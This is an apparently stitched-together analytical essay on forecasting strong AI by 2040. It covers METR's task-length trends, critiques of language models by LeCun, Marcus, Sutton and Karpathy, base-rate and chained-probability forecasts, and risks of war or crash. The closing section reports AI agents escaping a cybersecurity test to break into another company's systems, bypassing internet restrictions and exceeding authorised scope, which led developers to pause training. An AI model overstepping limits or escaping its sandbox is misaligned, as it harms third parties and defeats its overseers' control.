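His latest move shows how much a single report can change a forecast. Lifland and colleagues had made their previous forecasts less than three months earlier, and the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of the speed-up suggested by METR's report. METR's staff hadn't expected it either, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. His forecast moved this far in one autumn, so it could move back if the next report falls short of expectations.

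Most of these changes in the forecasts matter less for 2040 than the choice of forecaster. Shifting the Metaculus median from 2030 to 2032 lowers the probability of strong AI by 2040 by only about six percentage points, while choosing a different forecaster can change it by more than 60. A planner without a view of her own could start near 50%, well above the LEAP experts, who have predicted slower progress than occurred, and well below the AI Futures Project, which leaves out deliberate delay. If her definition of strong AI also requires continual learning, she should start lower, because almost none of these forecasters had to consider it.

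## The argument that present methods will not get there

The trends and most of the forecasts above depend on one kind of system, the large language model. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, and its developer then trains it further on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers. Several well-known researchers think this method will fall short of strong AI however much money developers spend on it. If they are right, METR's trend will level off, and a planner who extends it to 2040 will overestimate what AI can do by then.

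### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

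He argues that human intelligence depends on a model of how the world behaves, which lets a person predict what an action will do before trying it. He adds that text contains little of this knowledge, partly because writers leave out what everybody knows. He concludes that a system that learns mainly from text will lack it.

LeCun illustrates this with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. She has therefore taken in more data than the model, nearly all of it about the physical world.

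The comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, whereas people wrote the text to convey something. Children born blind receive none of this data and can still become lawyers or programmers. And if models need more visual data, developers can train them on video, as many already do.

One of LeCun's examples has also failed. In 2022 he said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove the model understands tables, but he would then need another test of understanding.

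Yann LeCun has better evidence in robotics. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports an October talk in Seoul in which he pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He also granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. That is a large concession if a planner defines strong AI as a remote worker. His objection applies mainly to HLMI, which includes physical work, and to office jobs that depend on a sense of space, such as redesigning a bathroom.

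A separate argument of LeCun's would apply to office work too. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is

$(1-e)^n$

which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. With *e* at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The flaw is in "irrecoverably". Suppose an agent produces a million tokens during a 16-hour task and succeeds half the time. The formula would then require *e* to be below one in a million. It is more likely that the agent makes plenty of mistakes and recovers from most of them, for example when a program it has written fails to run. Where nothing tells the agent that it has gone wrong, as in the expenses claims in OSWorld 2.0, LeCun's formula is closer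 to the truth.

His proposed alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns an observation, such as a few seconds of video, into an abstract summary. A predictor estimates the summary of the next moment, given some action. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. Because JEPA predicts summaries instead of pixels, it can leave out details that are unpredictable and irrelevant. For example, a system processing video of a road can predict where the car ahead will go without predicting how each leaf on the trees will move.

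Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, applied this approach to a robot arm, which picked up and moved objects it had not seen before. The result is encouraging for robotics, but the task is very different from the professional work in the assumption. LeCun has given a plausible account of what robots need, but much less reason to think that an AI system would need the same things to do accounting.

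### Marcus on rules and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it got the last digit wrong, because it had learned from its examples that the last digit was always 0. A person who saw the same examples would have inferred the rule "copy what you see" and applied it to any digit.

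Marcus thinks modern systems have the same weakness on a much larger scale. They do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. Since new cases keep arising, he expects the failures to continue however much data developers add. He would combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules and so work for every input the rules cover.

There are two good replies. First, the training data has become so broad that far fewer cases fall outside it. Second, a model asked to copy ten thousand binary numbers can now write and run a short program that handles odd numbers as well as even ones. Marcus says that a language model with a code interpreter is a hybrid of the kind he recommended. He has a point, but this also means that his objection no longer applies to the products people use, and a forecast of whether strong AI will exist doesn't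 depend on who deserves the credit.

The evidence from 2026 favours Marcus more on reliability than on generalisation. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are meant to be unfamiliar, so GPT-6 Astra's scores are hard to explain if a system can only handle what resembles its training data. But the best agent produced acceptable work on only about one freelance project in six, and agents still lose track of instructions and skip checks. Marcus would expect these failures, but so would someone who thinks agents are simply immature. The difference is that if Marcus is right, the rate of serious errors should level off well above a professional's, even in fields where developers have trained agents intensively. That has not happened in programming so far, and it is too early to tell in fields without automatic checks.

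### Learning from consequences

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, is an unusual critic of language models because the people who build them admire his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In it he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power have always eventually beaten methods with researchers' own knowledge built into them.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models rely on human knowledge in another form. In his view, an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, and learns from the consequences, whereas a language model learns to predict what a person would say next, not what will happen in the world. It also doesn't normally learn anything lasting from its work after deployment. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, much as earlier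 learning systems overtook hand-written rules.

Developers have already acted on part of this criticism. They now give models millions of tasks in programming and mathematics and reward the attempts that succeed, so the models learn from consequences. Sutton could answer that the developer picks the tasks and that this learning stops before a customer first uses the model. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, which supports both sides. Models improved fastest where they could learn from consequences, as Sutton would expect, but they were still language models.

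An employer may not need the kind of learning Sutton has in mind. If the developer retrained its model every three months on records of what had gone wrong, the model would improve on the job, with a delay. All its copies would improve together, which a human workforce can't do. This would work well for mistakes that many customers encounter. It would do little for a bookkeeper whose one client pays a supplier in two instalments, unless written notes about that arrangement were enough. Sutton's objection is therefore serious for the planner if her assumption includes the sentence about improvement without a new training run, and much less serious if it doesn't.

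### Karpathy and the cost of each nine

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving, accepts more of the present approach than Sutton does. In *AGI is still a decade away*, his interview with Patel in October 2025, he said that agents lacked continual learning, were bad at using computers and were not yet good enough to employ. He thought these problems could be solved, but that it would take about ten years.

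He also described a weakness in current reinforcement learning. A model may work on a problem for an hour and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right. If it was, training reinforces every step the model took, including wrong turns that happened not to matter. A person would review the hour and work out which steps had helped.

Karpathy bases his timeline mostly on the history of self-driving cars. Researchers demonstrated self-driving cars in the 1980s, and Karpathy took a nearly flawless ride in one around 2014, about a decade before driverless taxis became common in even a few cities. He explained the delay by saying that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

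METR's curve gives much the same result. In the rough formula used earlier to estimate a 99% horizon, going from 90% to 99% raises the odds of success from 9 to 99, so the horizon has to grow elevenfold. The next nine takes another factor of ten. Each nine therefore costs about 3.4 doublings:

| Doubling time | Time per extra nine |
|---|---|
| 4 months (fast recent rate) | 14 months |
| 7 months (METR's rate since 2019) | 2 years |
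| 19 months (80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks) | a little over 5 years |
| 33 months (if compute growth slows sharply) | 9 years |

If each additional nine of reliability takes two years, there is time for seven more by the end of 2040, which is more than almost any job requires, but if each takes nine years, there is time for only one. Karpathy's rule is therefore little help in forecasting 2040 without an estimate of how long each nine takes.

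The comparison with driving may also be too pessimistic. A car that makes a serious mistake can kill someone within a second, whereas people usually have time to catch mistakes in an office. Karpathy has argued that a lot of software resembles driving in this respect, since one error can expose millions of people's data, but few accounts departments need to be that reliable.

Progress since the interview has mostly been faster than he suggested. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write about 80% of it. His forecast of ten years from October 2025 gives a date of October 2035, so anyone who accepts it should expect strong AI five years before the end of the forecast period, even though other people often cite it as sceptical.

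### What AI researchers think of scaling

Many AI researchers share these critics' doubts. In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% also said neural networks alone are not enough.

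The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. They could choose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, the 76% figure comes from somewhere between 150 and 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to answer. The sampling error for a group that size would be no more than about seven points, too small to put the majority among those who answered in doubt, but it is unclear whether they resemble AI researchers in general.

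The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The question had no date, and "current AI approaches" meant those of late 2024 or early 2025. METR's 50% horizon has since risen from one hour to at least 16. Developers achieved this with larger models, but also with much more reinforcement learning, better tools and harnesses that manage a model's memory. A respondent who answered "unlikely" could say that these additions are the new ideas she thought necessary, while another could say that they are extensions of existing approaches and that she was wrong. Nobody can score the answers, because the question doesn't define what counts as a new approach.

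The 76% figure measures doubt about scaling, which is different from expecting AGI to be far away. In AI Impacts' survey from around the same time, the median date for HLMI, which is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, was 2042. The samples differ, but the obvious way to reconcile the results is that many researchers expected scaling to fail and something else to work. The chapter on robots and other embodied systems in AAAI's own report supports this reading, since it lists many unsolved problems but says there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to human-level performance.

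### A claimed proof of impossibility

The critics above think other methods could succeed. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that no method of learning from human data can produce human-like intelligence with realistic resources. If the proof is sound, it would apply in 2040 as much as in 2027.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and a behaviour that a person might show in it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A string of up to *n* bits describes a situation, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of human-like behaviours, and *B* is the set of all possible ones. Dr Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit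 *K*, such that

$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \dfrac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$

The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. The program only has to beat guessing by a margin ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their "Ingenia Theorem" states that it is intractable, meaning the resources needed to solve it grow astronomically with *n*.

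The proof works by contradiction and uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data in this problem are strings of bits, each labelled with a single bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which is true. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could give it the strings and labels, then test the program it produced on fresh examples. A program that beat a coin flip would show that the labels are predictable, and repeated failure over many runs would make it almost certain that they aren't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method can exist.

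Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives it data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, which could include the output of a code designed to be unbreakable. Without contradiction, a method could learn human behaviour very well and still be unable to break codes. The theorem shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

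Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in the ImageNet collection". Every step works as well as before, so the proof would show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

A defender could say that human behaviour is nearly as varied as arbitrary data, because a person with pen and paper can follow any procedure, including one that scrambles a message. Guerzhoy replies that nobody has proved this, and that if the data included what the person wrote down along the way, learning might become easy. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which doesn't exist. He adds that he hasn't proved that human-like AI is learnable.

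Even if the theorem were repaired, it would show only how the required computation grows as situations get more complicated, not how much is needed for the situations an accountant meets. Engineers routinely use solvers for SAT, a logic problem, to verify computer chips, although SAT is a standard example of a problem that is intractable in general. Doing an employer's work well is also different from behaving like a person. The proof therefore gives the planner no reason to lower her probability.

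In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion, arguing that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that AI will never cope with open-ended environments where the past is a poor guide to the future. The obvious reply is that a machine can work in such an environment without modelling all of it, as people do. A political argument with a stranger is fairly open-ended, and AI systems now change more minds in written arguments than champion debaters do. Landgrebe and Smith say that benchmark results like these don't answer their argument, because models may have seen the questions in training, the tests are often faulty, and developers aim at high scores. Those complaints are fair for many benchmarks but apply poorly to an experiment in which thousands of people talked to an AI and then said what they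 thought.

### What a fallen benchmark proves

AI models have quickly reached high scores on benchmarks that people expected to remain difficult for years. In November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath would resist AI for several years at least. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, which had 50 even harder, research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, came out in March 2025. The leading models scored in the low single digits, although people could solve every puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

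Sceptics can be wrong about a benchmark and still be right about the systems, because a benchmark is only a stand-in for the ability that its designers care about. If a sceptic says "these systems can't reason about new problems, so they will fail ARC-AGI-2", and the systems then pass, they may be able to reason about new problems, or a system may be able to pass the test without that ability. Developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them, and then the test measures something easier than it did at first. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that there is evidence of contaminated training data across widely used tests.

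A new result can weaken some objections to present methods without affecting others. Language models' success on FrontierMath, for example, is evidence against the view that they can only repeat what they have read, but not against LeCun, who grants that they are good at mathematics.

Still, a sceptic who expected a benchmark to hold has to become somewhat less confident when AI beats it, even if the test may be at fault. To use invented numbers, suppose a planner is 70% confident that present methods have a hard limit on new problems. If the limit exists, she thinks AI has a 30% chance of beating a benchmark like ARC-AGI-2 within two years, perhaps because developers train for it. Without the limit, she puts the chance at 80%. If AI does beat the benchmark in that time, her confidence in the limit should drop to 47%. A second, independent benchmark with the same odds would take it to 25%.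 Two benchmarks beaten by the same training trick should count as little more than one.

A sceptic could avoid the problem by saying in advance which result would change her mind. The Remote Labor Index is a better test for this than any set of puzzles, because paying clients notice whether an AI has the abilities that Marcus and Karpathy consider missing.

### From one method to all methods

Suppose that all these critics are right about language models. The planner's question is about 2040, though, and she needs to know whether any method will succeed by then. If *a* is the probability that present methods are enough, and *b* is the probability that researchers find another method in time if they aren't, then

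$P(\text{strong AI by 2040}) = a + (1-a)\,b$

With *a* at 40% and *b* at 25%, the total is 55%. If the critics persuade her to halve *a*, the total falls to 40%. If they persuade her that present methods have no chance, it is still 25%. Anyone arguing for a total below 10% must also argue that *b* is below 10%, and most of the critics don't make that argument.

Several critics of present methods think other methods could produce human-level AI. LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative, and in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade. Sutton has for years put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at about even. Marcus recommends hybrids, and Karpathy expects the missing parts within ten years. They disagree about which method will work, so some of them must be wrong about that, but none of them says that every method will fail. Of the people discussed here,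 only van Rooij and colleagues and Landgrebe and Smith make that claim, and their arguments are the weakest.

A better case for a low *b* could be based on how long new methods take to mature. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and GPT-4 came out six years later. LeCun set out his plan for world models in 2022, and four years later it has produced nothing that competes with language models at office work. If a new method needs six years to mature, researchers have to find it by about 2034 for it to be ready by 2040. Most of the money and talent goes into language models, which leaves less for the alternatives.

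However, the next method could run on the data centres that companies have built for language models, and coding agents can already do much of the engineering that experiments require. If it learned as efficiently as LeCun and Sutton hope, it would also depend less on growth in compute. Fourteen years is also a long time in this field. In 2012, fourteen years before these arguments, a neural network that could label photographs was a notable advance.

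Developers also tend to add new ideas to existing systems, as they did with reinforcement learning and code interpreters in language models. If a system has succeeded by 2040, people may disagree about whether it is a language model.

The critics are most convincing about lasting learning on the job, physical skill, and reliability where answers can't be checked automatically. A planner whose assumption requires either of the first two should go noticeably below the 50% suggested earlier. If it requires only reliable remote work, she should mostly move probability from the late 2020s to the 2030s and take only a little off the total. Legal and management work would be a good test. If developers spend several years training models for it and the rate of serious errors levels off well above that of professionals, Marcus will have been right about something that matters to employers, and she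 should lower *a* substantially.

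## Base rates, chains of obstacles and deliberate delay

A forecaster can doubt that strong AI will exist by 2040 without having any opinion about language models. People have been trying to build such a system for 70 years and haven't succeeded. Many things would have to go right for them to succeed in the next 14 years. A war, an economic crash or a law could also stop the work, even if engineers were close.

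### Seventy failed years

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should expect if she had gone into isolation that year and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This definition leaves out physical work, so it is closer to strong AI than to HLMI, although "any human" is a demanding standard.

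His model, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains with diagrams, treats each calendar year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each year without success is evidence that the chance is low. The mathematician Laplace used the same reasoning to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace started as if he had already seen one success and one failure, which makes the first attempt 50% likely to succeed. That starting point is absurd for AGI, because it implies a 91% chance of success within ten years of Dartmouth.

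Davidson therefore starts with one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures. The chance of success in the first year is 1/(*b* + 1), and after *n* real failures it is 1/(*b* + *n* + 1). To find the chance that the next *m* years all fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

$\dfrac{b+n}{b+n+1} \times \dfrac{b+n+1}{b+n+2} \times \dots \times \dfrac{b+n+m-1}{b+n+m} = \dfrac{b+n}{b+n+m}$

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success within those *m* years is

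$P = \dfrac{m}{b+n+m}$

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, and 14 attempts remain from 2027 to 2040.

| Chance of success in the first year | *b* | Chance of success in 2027–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 8% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 11% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 16% |

Davidson prefers values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. He bases these on comparisons between AGI and other achievements. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, and the median one took 75 years. Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of their notable open conjectures each year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggests a figure below 1 in 130. He considers these comparisons weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

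If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the 70 failures have lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Someone who says "they've been promising this since the fifties" and concludes that the chance by 2040 is 1% is therefore relying mostly on how hard she thought the problem was to begin with.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 1960 involved a few people and very slow machines, so it seems odd to count it the same as 2026. Davidson also tries defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, or in the compute of the largest training run. Both quantities have grown unusually fast, which packs more attempts into each recent year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036, made in 2021, was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted compute. (Part of the last increase comes from starting the count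 later, when computers comparable to a brain became affordable.)

The compute version is easy to extend to 2040, because the same formula works with tenfold increases in place of years. Starting from what a dollar would buy in 1956, the largest training run had grown by nearly 18 tenfold steps when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. Fivefold growth a year since then brings *n* to about 22. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 becomes a *b* of about 27 steps, if one doubling of total research effort is worth five doublings of compute, which is roughly Davidson's estimate. Suppose compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030 and then by 40% a year. That adds 4.3 steps by 2040, and

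$P = \dfrac{4.3}{27+22+4.3} \approx 8\%$

which is twice the figure from counting years. Fivefold growth all the way to 2040 would give 17%, but the world could not pay for it.

Davidson combined his versions, giving 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His low and high estimates were 1% and 18%.

One reader of the forum version of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, called the approach useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI was or how likely it was to succeed. The complaint is reasonable as applied to the number, which comes from rather loose comparisons. It matters less for the method, because the imaginary first trial is only a way of saying how long the whole job might take. A first-trial chance of 1 in 300 means even odds of success within 299 years. Davidson also tried models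 in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

The more serious weakness is that the method ignores so much evidence. The formula counts 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, as the same kind of failure as 1975. Davidson pointed out in 2021 that his near-term figures were probably too high, since AI was then nowhere near AGI. By 2026, ignoring the evidence more likely makes them too low.

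A planner can use Bayes' rule to add the missing evidence. To move from 8% to 50%, she needs evidence about 12 times as likely if strong AI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. (From 4%, she needs a factor of 24.) She would have the factor of 12 if she thought progress like that of 2021 to 2026 had a 60% chance of happening in a world on course for strong AI and a 5% chance otherwise. The 5% has some support, since superforecasters in 2022 put the chance of the Olympiad medal by 2025 at 2.3%. But she has to defend that number, and it would be higher if she thought AI could easily get this far and then stall.

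### Ten steps to 0.4%

Base rates treat AGI as a single event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, split it into ten events that all have to happen. They wrote it for a contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. Neither author is hostile to AI, as Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

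Their target is much harder to reach than strong AI. "Transformative AGI" has to do nearly all valuable human tasks, even physical ones, for less than $25 an hour, including the cost of training and any robot body. It also has to be in large-scale use before 2043. An AI that was as intelligent as a person, advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not qualify if it were expensive to run. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

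| Step | Probability by 2043 | Main reason for doubt | Effect of evidence from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Walking, driving and radiology proved much harder than expected | Raises it |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take people decades of practice | Raises it |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Matching a brain would have cost at least $250,000 an hour | Raises it |
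| Firms build cheap, capable robots | 60% | The world might need 40 million new ones a year | Little change |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | Factories and power stations take years to build | Raises it |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | Governments will react to threats to jobs and security | Mixed |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI might urge caution or act to slow its successors | Mixed |
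| War does not derail it | 70% | Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips | Little change |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | Engineered diseases are becoming easier to make | Little change |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | Investment would collapse | Little change |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | |

The step on learning is right that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, any faster than a person can. If AI had to learn every job that way, a system invented in 2040 would not qualify as a lawyer or a chemist until the 2060s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed possible ways round this, including simulated tasks and huge collections of data about how people work, but doubted that these would succeed quickly enough.

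The running-cost step lowers the probability the most. They estimated that a brain performs between $10^{20}$ and $10^{21}$ operations a second. A leading chip of 2023 performed about $10^{15}$ in practice and cost perhaps $2.50 an hour, so imitating one brain would take 100,000 to a million chips. They expected chips to become no more than about 100 times more cost-efficient, so the rest of the required 100,000-fold fall in cost would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. They had little idea how much computation AI would need, so they spread their probability evenly from less than a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation to more than ten thousand times as much.

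In the Center for AI Safety's freelance tests, Claude Fable 5 had a limit of $150 for a median project of 11.5 hours. That comes to $13 for each hour of professional work attempted, or about $83 for each hour completed acceptably at its 15.8% success rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' lower figure for 2023 is 3,000 times that. They could reply that the other five sixths of the projects might need far more computation, but they would have to argue that the cost will jump by orders of magnitude between current systems and the finished one.

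Progress on the other steps has been uneven. Reinforcement learning on many simulated tasks at once avoids the soufflé problem wherever software can check the result. Driverless taxis, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used as an example of failure, are now in large-scale use. They also called 50% annual growth in the chip designer Nvidia's data-centre revenue "blistering". At that rate, the revenue would have been about $60 billion a year by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026) reports $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. Higher prices account for some of the growth, so chip production has grown less than revenue. Robots still struggle in places that nobody has prepared for them.

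### Why long chains give small numbers

Ten steps that are each 90% likely have a joint probability of 35%. The joint probability falls to 11% if each step is 80% likely, and to 3% if each is 70% likely. Few people like to call anything uncertain more than 95% likely, so anyone who divides a forecast into enough steps can make almost any event look improbable.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves, citing a well-known forecast by Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver's estimates were probably too low for the later stages, because a candidate who has survived five stages is more likely than not to survive the sixth. The other common mistake is to leave out alternative routes. If one path to a goal has a 10% chance, there may be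 four more that the forecaster hasn't thought of.

They answer that their steps are general enough to cover any route that runs on ordinary transistors. They also say they did adjust for earlier successes, for example by assuming that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. When they applied the framework to 2100, they got 41%, which they take as evidence that it is not rigged to produce small numbers.

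The check is less reassuring than it looks. The step on fast learning drops out by 2100, and the other nine probabilities are all high, so their product is fairly high. Nobody disputed that, and it doesn't show that the figures for 2043 properly reflect the success of earlier steps. The figure for running costs almost certainly doesn't. Researchers find out that an algorithm works by running it, so if they have found one that works by 2043, it can't need ten thousand brains' worth of computation, because nobody could have afforded to test it. Yet half of the probability in this step is on systems that need more computation than a brain. Removing that half doubles the step from 16% to 32%, before considering any evidence from 2026.

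The table below groups the steps to show how much each kind of change matters. The first column of figures comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and the others are illustrative guesses for 2040.

| Steps | Original | Same definition, 2026 evidence | Remote work only | Remote work, linked steps, early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and fast learning | 24% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Running cost | 16% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
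| Robots | 60% | 60% | not needed | not needed |
| Chips and power | 46% | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| None of the five derailments | 38% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| **Product** | **0.4%** | **6%** | **19%** | **40%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast holds up rather well under their own definition. Even with much more generous figures, the overall probability is 6%, and they had warned that it would be hard to get above 10%. A planner who needs cheap robots and worldwide deployment by 2040 should take that low probability seriously.

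The total triples when the assumption covers only remote work and requires one system on sale instead of hundreds of millions of artificial workers. It then doubles in the last column, which assumes that good algorithms also tend to learn quickly and run cheaply, and that strong AI would come early enough to avoid some of the derailments. No single figure in that column is extreme. The method gives 19% or 40% depending on how closely someone thinks its steps are connected, so it can't settle whether the chance is nearer one in five or one in two. It is mainly useful for making people say which step they expect to fail.

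### War and financial crashes

War is the largest accidental risk. In 2019, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. The chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, has said that its factories could not operate after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. Factories elsewhere could take over some of the work, but that would take years.

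In July 2021, a group of six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years. If the implied yearly risk stays constant, the chance of such a conflict between 2027 and 2040 is 34%. Forecasters on Metaculus were more pessimistic in 2023, giving a 40% chance of an invasion by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and thought such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past their deadline.

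That 75% depends on their belief that transformative AGI would arrive in the last few years before 2043, if at all, so even a short delay would make it miss that date. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimate of the risk substantially. If strong AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, a war would have to start within five years and delay it by more than eight to push it past 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2039, a war at almost any time before then could be enough.

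They assume one economic depression every 200 years and put the risk of derailment at 5%. That seems low for AI, because investors could lose faith in data centres without a general depression. The length of the delay would depend on whether they came back. If the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests doubles every seven months in good times and every 33 months when compute grows slowly, it will reach one year in 2031 without a crash. A crash from 2028 to 2030, followed by a full recovery, would delay this until about the beginning of 2034. If slow growth began in 2028 and never ended, AI wouldn't reach this milestone until 2045.

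There are precedents for a recovery. Internet use kept growing after technology shares collapsed in 2000, and telephone companies later made good use of cables whose original owners had gone bankrupt. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s.

### The pauses of 2026

When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023, deliberate delay was mostly a proposal in open letters. In 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28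 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

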